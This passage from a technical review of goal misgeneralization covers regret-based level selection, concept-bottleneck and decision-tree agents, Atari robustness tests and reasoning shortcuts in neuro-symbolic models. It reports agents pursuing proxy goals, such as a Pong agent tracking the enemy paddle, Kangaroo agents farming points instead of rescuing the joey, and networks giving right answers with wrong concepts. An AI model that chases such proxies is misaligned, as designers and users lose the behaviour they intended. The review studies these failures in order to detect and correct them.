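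The maze results may follow the same pattern. If the network learns one feature much more readily than another, most seeds lead to the same goal, and a forecast from the recipe can be nearly certain. But if the two are about equally easy to learn, as the red and green channels seem to be, the goal depends on the seed, and a forecast can only give probabilities. Testing this would require training networks with many seeds for each of Brown and Young's histories.

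### Choosing training levels that expose a wrong goal

Developers can also try to change the goal an agent learns, without changing its network, by choosing different training levels. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels helped, but the designers had to know that the coin's position was the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a way to find useful levels without that knowledge.

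Their main example is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Going to the cheese is the true goal, and going to the corner is a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. In a "distinguishing" level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal, for example because the cheese is somewhere else. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets.

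Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. The paper's first theorem shows why this can fail. Suppose rewards in each level range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner does perfectly in the other 99% and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training stops when the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. If 90% of the levels the mouse encounters in deployment are distinguishing, and it loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss is then more than 0.72. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and its likelihood depends on the learner's inductive bias.

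Minimax expected regret training adds an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The agent trains to reduce its regret on those levels. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary will pick levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. If the adversary picked levels for low reward instead, it could choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach and the mouse can't learn anything.

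The second theorem guarantees that if an agent trained with this method has regret within *ε* of the minimum on the worst possible mix of levels, its average reward is within *ε* of the best possible on any mix the adversary could have chosen. Because the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. The trained agent's regret is therefore at most *ε* on the worst mix, and no higher on the mix it meets in use.

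This guarantee has demanding conditions. The developers must be able to create the distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them, and training must get close to the minimum. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. But nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds: the maze with the cheese in the corner, a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish, and a maze where the mouse needs keys to open chests. In the chest maze, keys are scarce in most training levels, so an agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake. Standard training produced the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze.

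The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best method stored high-regret levels and edited them to make similar ones. When a separate program solved each maze to find the exact maximum reward, this method worked in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. If the edits could also turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, the original mix did not need to contain any. Some of the trained agents still did badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

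A theory of learning in stages may help explain why rare levels have so little effect in standard training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a version of the corner maze without inner walls. The agents first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and an estimate of the policy's complexity rose.

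The theory describes an idealised learner that starts with a simple policy and switches to a more complex, lower-regret one once it has seen enough episodes. The switch comes at about *n** episodes, where

*n** / log *n** = (extra complexity) / (regret saved per episode)

Going to the cheese instead of the corner reduces regret only in distinguishing levels. If those levels become ten times rarer, the right-hand side of the formula becomes ten times larger, and the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many episodes. An adversary that shows them more often should make the learner switch earlier. Nobody has proved that ordinary training follows this formula. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran standard training for much longer in the dish maze, it still worked with slightly rarer distinguishing levels.

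The main practical difficulty is measuring regret, because developers rarely know the best possible reward in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate based on the highest reward the agent had earned in that level. This failed in the maze with keys and chests, where the level-editing method did worse than standard training. Distinguishing levels in that maze have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by luck. The estimate of the best possible reward is then too low, and the adversary passes over levels that would have corrected the agent's goal. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimates often miss challenging levels, and more so in larger environments. Their new estimate identified such levels better. Combined with a new way of generating levels,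 it outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

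## Experiments on agents given objects, concepts and rules

Designers can also change the agent itself, rather than its training levels, so that it has to work with objects, concepts or rules they have chosen. Researchers have tried this in simple video games and compared the results with those of ordinary neural agents. The experiments so far give good evidence that built-in structure makes an agent's goal easier to read and correct, but much less evidence that it leads the agent to learn the right goal unaided.

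### An agent that has to use named objects

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) for nine Atari games. An ordinary game-playing network goes straight from the pixels on the screen to a move. A SCoBot works in stages:

1. An object extractor turns recent frames into a list of objects, such as "ball" or "enemy paddle", with properties such as position, size and colour.
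2. Formulas chosen by the designers compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one.
3. An action selector picks a move using only these named quantities.

The action selector starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A standard algorithm then trains a decision tree to imitate the network, and the tree plays the game. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions that ends in an action, so a person can follow the questions that led to any move. In one position in *Skiing*, for example, the agent steered right because its signed horizontal distance from the left flag was greater than 15 pixels.

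Delfosse and colleagues' object extractor read objects from the game's working memory, so it needed no training and gave their positions almost perfectly. A system that works from a camera would need a detector, which makes mistakes, and its "ball" might not always mean a ball (a problem called a reasoning shortcut). To imitate a weaker detector, the researchers made the extractor miss 5% of objects and randomly shifted the positions of the rest by a few pixels. Agents that kept the neural action selector learned to play about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*. This test covers random errors, but a detector that consistently confuses two objects could do more harm. The list of concepts also lacked some that agents need, such as a way to represent the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

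With these near-perfect objects, SCoBots scored about as well as pixel-based agents across the nine games. The bottleneck therefore reduced capability only a little, so the goals the two kinds of agent learned can be compared.

### The same shortcut in Pong

In *Pong*, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBot trained on this game and found that the agent largely ignored the ball and chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's.

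This works because the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. The researchers found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the enemy and the ball over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent that lines up with the enemy is therefore nearly always lined up with the ball, just as an agent that ran to the wall in CoinRun nearly always got the coin. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the enemy the more reliable guide.

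The researchers then hid the enemy's paddle, but the enemy kept playing. The table shows the agent's points minus the enemy's, averaged over three seeds. Random play scores −20.7.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Enemy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that sees pixels | 16.4 | Falls to the level of random play |
| SCoBot | 17.2 | Falls to the level of random play |
| SCoBot with the enemy deleted from its list of objects | 17.5 | Can still play |

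The SCoBot had a named concept for the ball and could compute the ball's distance from its paddle. It still learned the same shortcut as the neural network, because having the right concept available did not make it favor that concept over another that worked equally well. Nobody had forecast this result, even though *Pong* is one of the oldest and most widely used tests in the field, and the researchers describe the shortcut as previously unknown.

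Hiding the enemy only partly reveals what the agent was pursuing. It may have been trying to line up with the enemy, or to return the ball, using the enemy to locate it. In a second variation, the enemy stands still after returning the ball, so lining up with the enemy and returning the ball require different positions. An agent that follows the enemy then misses the ball, whichever aim it had. If a system's goals are defined by what it does when options conflict, this agent's goal in practice was to follow the enemy.

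Three seeds are also too few to measure how much outcomes vary between seeds. The lowest possible score in *Pong* is −21, so an average at the level of random play means all three agents failed. But even if 63% of seeds led to some other strategy, three agents picked at random would still have about a 5% chance of all learning the shortcut.

### Reading a goal before testing it

The tree did help the researchers notice the problem. Before this work, an auditor would probably have examined a neural *Pong* agent with an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect its decisions. The maps Delfosse and colleagues made highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an auditor could easily have concluded that the agent was playing for the right reasons. Such maps show which objects matter to an agent but not how it uses them, while the tree shows the exact quantity each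 move is based on.

A tree that imitates a network can also mislead an auditor if it imitates the network poorly. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured this in *Pendulum*, a task where the agent swings a rod upright and keeps it there. A neural network scored −191, and a small tree trained to imitate it scored −1,251, where scores closer to zero are better. An auditor who read that tree would learn how the tree behaves, but not much about the network. SCoBots avoid part of this problem because the tree the auditor reads is the one that plays the game.

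Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly. This is difficult because each test in a tree gives only a yes or a no. If a test is whether an object is more than 15 pixels away, changing the threshold to 15.1 will usually leave every answer the same, so the training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust it. SYMPOL first passes the difference between the measurement and the threshold through a smooth curve that runs from 0 to 1, then rounds the result to a yes or a no. The tree acts on the rounded answer, but the training algorithm ignores the rounding and uses the smooth curve to work out how to adjust the threshold. The finished policy is already an ordinary decision tree, so there is no conversion step that could change its behavior. It scored −323 in *Pendulum*.

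The researchers used SYMPOL for a case study of goal misgeneralization in DistShift, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task, but the rules in its decision tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to get around lava or look for the goal. The researchers concluded from the tree alone that the agent had not learned the intended task. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck.

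This is the clearest case in these experiments of someone identifying a wrong goal before a test exposed it. The researchers had to train the agent before they could read its tree, so the case is evidence that the agent was legible after training, but not that its goal could be predicted beforehand. The tree structure also did not lead to a better goal. Neural agents trained on the same level failed in the same way, though their failure would have been harder to anticipate. Because the tree-based agent got stuck when the level changed, it is debatable whether it was competently pursuing another goal or had memorised a route.

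This kind of legibility also depends on the tree being small. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, counting both questions and final actions, while the larger imitation trees in the same study had about 292. A person can check 50 nodes in one sitting, but larger trees are harder to check. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that trees work very well on tables of data but have serious limitations with images and text. For those inputs, a designer would first need another component to turn the input into named features, as the object extractor does for SCoBots.

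### Correcting a wrong goal

Once Delfosse and colleagues knew what the *Pong* agent was doing, they could fix it simply by deleting the enemy from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent did as well as the old one in the ordinary game and could also play with the enemy hidden. It did this by returning nearly vertical shots that are hard for the enemy to catch.

This repair relies on the built-in structure, which lets a designer delete the enemy's position by removing one item from a list. An agent that never receives that position cannot base its moves on it, whatever the random seed. In a pixel-based network, the position is mixed in with everything else on the screen. A designer could erase the enemy from the training images instead, but would need a way to find it in each one. Deleting the position does not guarantee that the agent will follow the ball, because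 the agent could still learn another shortcut from the remaining concepts.

Other repairs in these studies changed the reward or the training levels, which designers can also do for ordinary neural agents. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. According to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points overall than climbing. Both the pixel-based agents and the unguided SCoBots therefore tended to stay there and punch. Unlike in CoinRun, the wrong behaviour earned more reward than the intended one.

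The researchers added a bonus for moving towards the joey, which rewarded the kangaroo for moving up and for moving left or right, depending on her floor. SCoBots trained with the bonus, and with some concepts removed, then completed the level in every evaluation. But the pixel-based agents in the comparison did not get the bonus, so the result does not show that built-in concepts were necessary. The named objects mainly made the bonus easy to write, since a few lines of code could refer directly to the player's position.

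A reward written in terms of named objects can still be wrong. In *Skiing*, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags and added a reward based on its distance from them. The agent learned to stop and stay between two flags. The researchers had to add a second reward for speed before it skied down the slope properly. The concepts "player", "flag" and "distance" were accurate, but the researchers had used them to specify the wrong reward.

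In DistShift, Marton and colleagues corrected the tree's learned goal by retraining it on levels with the goal and the lava in random positions. The tree then learned to recognise the goal and walk to it. Langosco and colleagues used the same remedy when they moved the coin in some of the CoinRun levels. By reading the tree, Marton and colleagues could see that they needed more varied levels and could check the result, but it was training on those levels that changed the learned goal.

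These repairs also required someone who already knew the intended goal. The researchers deleted the enemy because they knew a *Pong* player should watch the ball. They rewarded climbing because the game's manual describes the rescue. If they hadn't known which concept mattered, they could still have seen from the tree which one the agent used, but they wouldn't have known whether to delete it.

### Do concept-based agents cope better when the game changes?

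Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They created HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. They trained agents on 17 ordinary games and tested them on about 30 variations, most of which should be easier than the original or equally hard. In *Freeway*, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

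The researchers also recruited 128 people to check that the variations were easy for humans. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, mostly by a lot. They were slightly lower in *Bank Heist*, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze.

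Every type of agent did worse overall on the variations. To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play and measured how much of the remainder the agent lost:

drop = [(*M* − *R*) − (*M*′ − *R*′)] / |*M* − *R*|

Here *M* is the agent's score in the original game, *R* is the score of random play, and *M′* and *R′* are the same scores in the variation. In ordinary *Pong*, an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 18. When the enemy stood still after returning the ball, the agent scored −15. If random play scores about −21 in both versions, the agent's lead over random play shrank from 39 points to 6, a drop of about 85%.

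SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at about 20%, and their scores fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games used in the human study. This is the best evidence in the comparison that built-in objects make behaviour more stable in new situations. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the variations test several things at once. Some change only colours. A pixel-based PPO agent fell from 99 to −1 in *Boxing* when its own character turned red, which looks more like a failure to recognise the character than a change in the agent's goal. Agents that receive a list of objects from the game's memory are largely protected from such changes, but agents that rely on a real camera and detector might not be. The object-based agents' scores also often dropped sharply when a variation changed how the game worked.

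IMPALA, a purely neural agent, also performed fairly well on the variations. It had no built-in objects, but it used a more elaborate network than the standard one and a different training method. Its average score on the variations stayed above that of expert human players, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The table compares it with PPO and with DQN, an older algorithm, in two games. In the *Kangaroo* variation, the monkeys and coconuts are harmless, so the way to the joey is safe.

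| Agent | Pong | Pong, enemy stands still | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 9,669 | 19 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 6,244 | 0 |

IMPALA kept most of its score in *Pong*, which suggests that a neural agent can avoid relying on the enemy even when the enemy remains in its inputs. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may be responsible, but they did not test this separately. In *Kangaroo*, IMPALA did no better than the other two agents. All three scored almost nothing once the danger was gone, though a player only had to climb up and collect the joey. This is what we would expect if the agents had learned to punch monkeys for points. IMPALA's stability in *Pong* was therefore a poor guide to its goal in *Kangaroo*.

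Blüml and colleagues asked whether human inductive biases help align agents with the intended task. They concluded that dividing the world into objects helps but is not enough. They still consider richer human biases the most promising route, and suggest adding causal models of the world, reusable skills and an understanding of other agents' beliefs, but their experiments did not test these additions. Some of the team also built SCoBots, which makes their conclusion that objects are not enough more persuasive than their optimism about richer biases.

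### Logic as a temporary teacher

Built-in structure could also guide an agent early in training and then be removed. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, with a method called H²RL. Designers first train separate skills for each game, such as climbing or dealing with enemies, each with its own reward. In *Kangaroo*, the reward for climbing comes when the kangaroo reaches certain positions. The designers also write logical rules that choose between the skills. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, one rule sends the player up for air when oxygen is low, the player has collected a diver, and no enemy is in the way.

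During pretraining, the logic and an ordinary neural network control the agent together. A third component, the gate, sets how much weight each receives:

*π* = *β* *π*_logic + (1 − *β*) *π*_network

Each *π* is a set of probabilities for the possible moves, and *β* is the weight on the logic. If the logic gives climbing a probability of 0.8, the network gives it 0.1, and *β* is 0.75, the agent climbs with probability 0.625. The agent then learns from the result. After pretraining, the designers remove the logic and keep training the network.

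For DQN and C51, a related algorithm, the logic instead plays the game, and the network learns from recordings of that play. The built-in structure only supplies training data, and the finished network contains no rules or named objects.

Using five seeds with six runs each, Ye and colleagues checked how high the agents climbed in *Kangaroo*, where the joey is on the fourth floor.

| Agent | Reached floor 2 | Reached floor 3 | Reached floor 4 |
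|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, DQN and C51 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logic and skills alone | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| PPO combined with logic | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| DQN pretrained with logic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C51 pretrained with logic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that built-in structure can change which goal an agent pursues. The plain agents never left the bottom floor, while the pretrained DQN and C51 agents reached the top every time, even though the logic used to pretrain them usually failed to get there. The PPO result comes from the combined agent, which still used the logic, so it does not show what happens after the logic is removed. Five seeds are also too few to rule out exceptions.

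Further tests help identify which part of the structure mattered. One PPO agent received the list of objects along with the pixels, but no logic. It scored 14,247 points and never reached the third floor. This matches the *Pong* result, where naming the ball did not make the agent follow it. Another agent, which used a neural network instead of logical rules to choose between skills, also never reached the third floor. The rules appear to have made the difference, and they contained the designers' view of what the agent should do and when.

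The scores also show why reward is a poor measure of whether an agent has the intended goal. Plain PPO scored about 14,600 points in *Kangaroo* without leaving the bottom floor, while the combined agent scored about 5,000 but achieved the intended goal of reaching the joey in half of its runs.

In the long run, however, climbing was probably the better way to earn points in this version of the game. The game returns to the first level after each ending, so an agent that keeps completing the level can keep collecting points. The pretrained DQN agent scored about 115,000, compared with about 15,000 for plain DQN. After further training without the logic, the pretrained PPO network reached about 132,000. The plain agents seem to have learned early to collect points from an easy source and never found the better one. Pretraining got the agents past that strategy, and the game's own reward then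 reinforced climbing.

A goal taught this way might not last if the reward favoured something else. In the mathematical model by Barzdukas and colleagues, policies that earn less reward than the best one gradually lose their share of the mixture. If punching monkeys had earned more reward, further training might have brought that behaviour back. Ye and colleagues did not test this case, and they report floor-by-floor success only for agents that had not had the further training.

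The method also depends on the quality of the rules. In *Seaquest*, all three pretrained agents scored lower than their plain versions: 1,802 against 3,247 for PPO, 1,966 against 3,259 for DQN, and 2,774 against 4,381 for C51. Ye and colleagues suspect that their rules or skills for this game were poorly designed. Further training without the logic raised the PPO agent's score to 4,759, but the researchers warn that an agent may follow badly designed or biased rules rigidly, and that these may be hard to override with further training.

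## Whether built-in symbols keep their intended meaning

SCoBots read their objects from the game's memory, but a system that works from camera images has to learn what its symbols refer to, usually without labels for them. It can learn the wrong meanings and still give the right answers. This is called a reasoning shortcut, and it limits how much an auditor can conclude from the system's rules.

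### How a network learns its symbols

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design of these systems in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A neural network takes an image and assigns each concept a probability. Fixed rules then turn these probabilities into an answer. The network is trained using only the correct answers, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

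Suppose a self-driving car has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and its network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. If stopping was correct, training adjusts the network to raise that probability.

But the image may show a pedestrian and no traffic light. Training still rewards the network for raising the red-light probability, since either symbol leads to "stop". It even rewards this mistake more than the correct reading, because a small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of stopping eight times as much as an equal increase in the pedestrian probability (0.8 against 0.1). Training therefore tends to reinforce whichever reading the network already rates as more probable.

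### Twenty-seven ways to read one rule

The two concepts allow four true situations, and the network could map each one to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. The table shows how many of these always lead to the right answer. The last column adds a second graded task, "stop for pedestrians only", which the network has to solve using the same two symbols.

| True situation | Reports that give the right answer | Number | Number with both tasks |
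|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian, red light or both | 3 | 2 |
| Red light only | Pedestrian, red light or both | 3 | 1 |
| Both | Pedestrian, red light or both | 3 | 2 |
| All four situations | | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |

Only one of the 27 readings has the intended meaning. The other 26 are shortcuts, and more images cannot rule them out because they give the right answer in every possible situation. With the pedestrians-only task, four readings remain, and the "pedestrian" symbol is correct in all of them. The network could still report a red light incorrectly, but only when a pedestrian is also present.

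The misreadings matter when someone reuses the symbols. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine engineers putting the trained network into an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives on. Of the 27 readings, 15 would make it drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation, and another eight would make it stop needlessly at some red lights. The four that drive it correctly are the same four that fit the pedestrians-only task, because that task has the same rule as the ambulance.

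An auditor could read the original car's rule and find nothing wrong with it. But when the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system's explanation would cite a red light that wasn't there.

The same thing can happen with an agent's goals. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes an agent that must reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. It can collect the two items in either order, so it loses no reward by swapping their symbols. But if its designers later reused the swapped symbols in a task that needed only the gem, the agent would go for the pickaxe.

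### When shortcuts arise

The formal account generalises the count. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts, *α*(*g*) the combination the network reports, and *β* the rule that turns a combination into an answer. A reading *α* fits the training data if

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is one less than the number of readings that fit, because the intended reading also fits. This count assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that each combination of concepts has one correct answer. If only the intended reading fits, a network that always answers correctly must have learned it, at least in the main designs. If two readings fit, any mixture of them also fits in designs based on probability.

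According to Marconato and colleagues, four things determine the count:

- **Rules.** If every combination of concepts had a different answer, only the intended reading would fit. "Or" gives three combinations the same answer.
- **Training data.** Suppose a network has to add handwritten digits and has seen only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.
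- **Architecture.** Suppose the task is to say whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. A network that reads both digits together has 16 fitting readings. If it has to read each digit separately and in the same way, two remain: the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 1.
- **Training objective.** Training can reward something besides the answer, such as being able to redraw the image from the symbols, and this rules out some readings.

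A large number of possible shortcuts does not prove that a network will learn one, just as counting possible schemers does not show that training produces one. But experiments suggest that networks often do learn shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using data that covered every pair. Depending on the method, 83% to 100% of the networks with nearly perfect answers had learned a shortcut, but none had when the network had to read each digit separately.

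Reading each digit separately was not enough to preserve the intended meanings when the data were incomplete. In a version with only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, all either both even or both odd, one method scored 99.3 for its sums and 0.2 for the digits. These are F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections into a number from 0 to 100. On BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts, a system scored 71.4 for its driving decisions but only 39.4 for its concepts.

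### Remedies and what they cost

The table shows how four remedies changed F1 scores in the same study. Each row is an average of ten runs with DeepProbLog, a method that applies the rules as a fixed final layer.

| Remedy | Task | Answer score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Driving | 71.4 → 68.2 | 39.4 → 60.5 |
| Entropy | Driving | 71.4 → 72.1 | 39.4 → 48.1 |
| Reconstruction | Adding even or odd pairs | 85.1 → 79.8 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
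| Also predicting the product | Adding digits | 68.1 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 99.8 |

Concept labels directly specify what each symbol should mean. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the only general, certain way to avoid shortcuts. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, and 21 yes/no concepts have about two million combinations. The labels also have to be correct. In the driving data, annotators had often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the network learned to do the same.

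Another method needs only a few labelled examples. The network compares each new image with the examples and picks the concept whose examples are most similar. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that with one example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes. The method's theory assumes that images of the same concept form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. This is less likely in street scenes, and the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists the driving data as a case where neither this method nor ordinary concept labels removed every shortcut.

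Adding tasks worked best in the table, but it depends on choosing the right tasks. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, asking for the product as well as the sum cuts the number of readings that fit from 60 to four. The network could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither swap changes a sum or a product. Asking whether the first digit is larger would rule out those swaps, but asking only for the sum and this comparison leaves other shortcuts. For example, a network could read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums and both comparisons right. Asking all three questions leaves only the correct reading. Each new task also needs its own correct answers, and there is no general method for finding a set of tasks that removes every shortcut.

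Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the image from its symbols. This discourages it from using one symbol for two different digits, because the symbol would not specify which digit to draw. The network can still swap digits, because if it consistently labels a 4 as "3", it can learn to draw a 4 from the symbol "3". Redrawing a whole street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

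Entropy training encourages the network to use all its symbols about equally often. It takes little compute and discourages trivial solutions, which *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats as a separate kind of shortcut. In an example from *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a network sees three digits and learns only that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0. Spreading its readings over all ten digits rules that out but does not make them correct.

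Combining remedies can help where each fails alone. On the even-and-odd task, DeepProbLog's concept score was still 0.1 with labels for some of the concepts. Adding entropy raised it to 88.0, and adding reconstruction as well raised it to 96.2. With all three remedies, another method, which uses the rules only as a penalty during training, scored just 47.2. A developer therefore has to check the concepts in the finished system, which again requires some labels.

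### Extra information in named concepts

Concept labels only partly solve the problem, because an accurate symbol can still carry information that its name does not suggest. This is called leakage, and researchers have studied it mainly in concept bottlenecks. Suppose a CoinRun agent's bottleneck outputs a score from 0 to 1 for "coin to the left", where anything below 0.5 means no. The bottleneck could output 0.1 when the end wall is close and 0.3 when it is far away. Both scores correctly indicate that there is no coin to the left, but the next layer could use the difference to steer towards the wall.

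In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues measured leakage. They ranked the concepts from least to most related to the answer, then predicted the answer from the first concept, the first two and so on, once with the concepts' true values and once with the network's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true values do, they contain extra information. On a scale from 0 to 1, standard bottlenecks trained on human labels leaked 0.10 in a bird-recognition task, 0.18 in a task with pictures of simple shapes, and 0.41 when predicting celebrities' gender from photographs. In the celebrity task, "big lips" and "bald" appeared to leak most.

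One response is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the next layer, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses. This would stop the CoinRun agent from using the difference between 0.1 and 0.3, but the agent could still pass on some information by getting certain concepts wrong.

Removing leakage can also make a system less capable. If the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires, the system may need the leaked information to answer accurately. Some designs explicitly let the final layer use other information from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting these designs to the named concepts can make their answers much worse. Designers may therefore have to improve the list of concepts or accept a system that is either less capable or harder to interpret.

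A low leakage score does not prove that concepts keep their intended meaning either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, using one training run of each. On a measure of how much extra information the concepts carry about the answer, a standard bottleneck scored 0.0523 and an "energy-based" one scored 0.0017. But the energy-based design scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An auditor who trusted the score would be examining concepts that the system barely uses. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also found, in tests on synthetic data, that the stability of its leakage measure depended on the classifier used to compute it.

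### Concepts from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, could supply the missing labels. Their training may already have taught them what a pedestrian looks like, so designers would rely on a learned prior to give the built-in symbols their meaning. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider this plausible for simple concepts, because a model has to distinguish colours and shapes to match huge numbers of images with their captions.

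Debole and colleagues tested the idea with three such models and found that the quality of the labels varied greatly. On birds, Grounding DINO was right 97% of the time when it reported a concept, and it found 90% of the concepts present. On computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, the figures for the best model, CLIP, were only 32% and 30%. The researchers suspect that these pictures were unlike the models' training data, since the models had surely learned the colours and shapes.

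The table gives their results for the celebrity photographs, averaged over five runs. Answer scores are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The concept score measures how well the network's scores for a concept separate images that have it from images that don't, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of concept labels | Answer score | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
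| CLIP, used directly | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CLIP, used to train a network | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

A developer who looked only at the answers would choose one of the CLIP systems over the one trained on human labels, even though the CLIP system's concepts are much worse. These vision-language models are small and old by current standards, and Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to label images better, so the low concept scores may be out of date. The gap between answers and concepts is harder to dismiss, because the system trained on human labels had it too.

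In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein and Naik (2025) propose a bigger change. They would prompt a large pretrained model to supply the symbols for an ordinary program instead of training concept networks from scratch. This avoids the training that produced the shortcuts in the driving example, but it doesn't ensure that the symbols are right. Models that write both the symbols and the program can produce badly grounded symbols that still lead to accurate answers. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues compares this failure to reasoning shortcuts.

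### Is a countable ambiguity easier to handle?

Researchers in the field regard the problem as unsolved. Marra and colleagues summarise discussions at a workshop held in October 2026 by CNRS, the French national research organisation. They name shared meaning between the neural and symbolic parts as one of two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required. A system may provably satisfy its formal rules and still not do what its user wanted, because the proof doesn't show that the symbols mean what the user takes them to mean. The same applies to a shield that relies on a learned detector. Marra and colleagues list several remedies, including concept labels and letting users correct individual concepts, but say that each addresses only part of the challenge.

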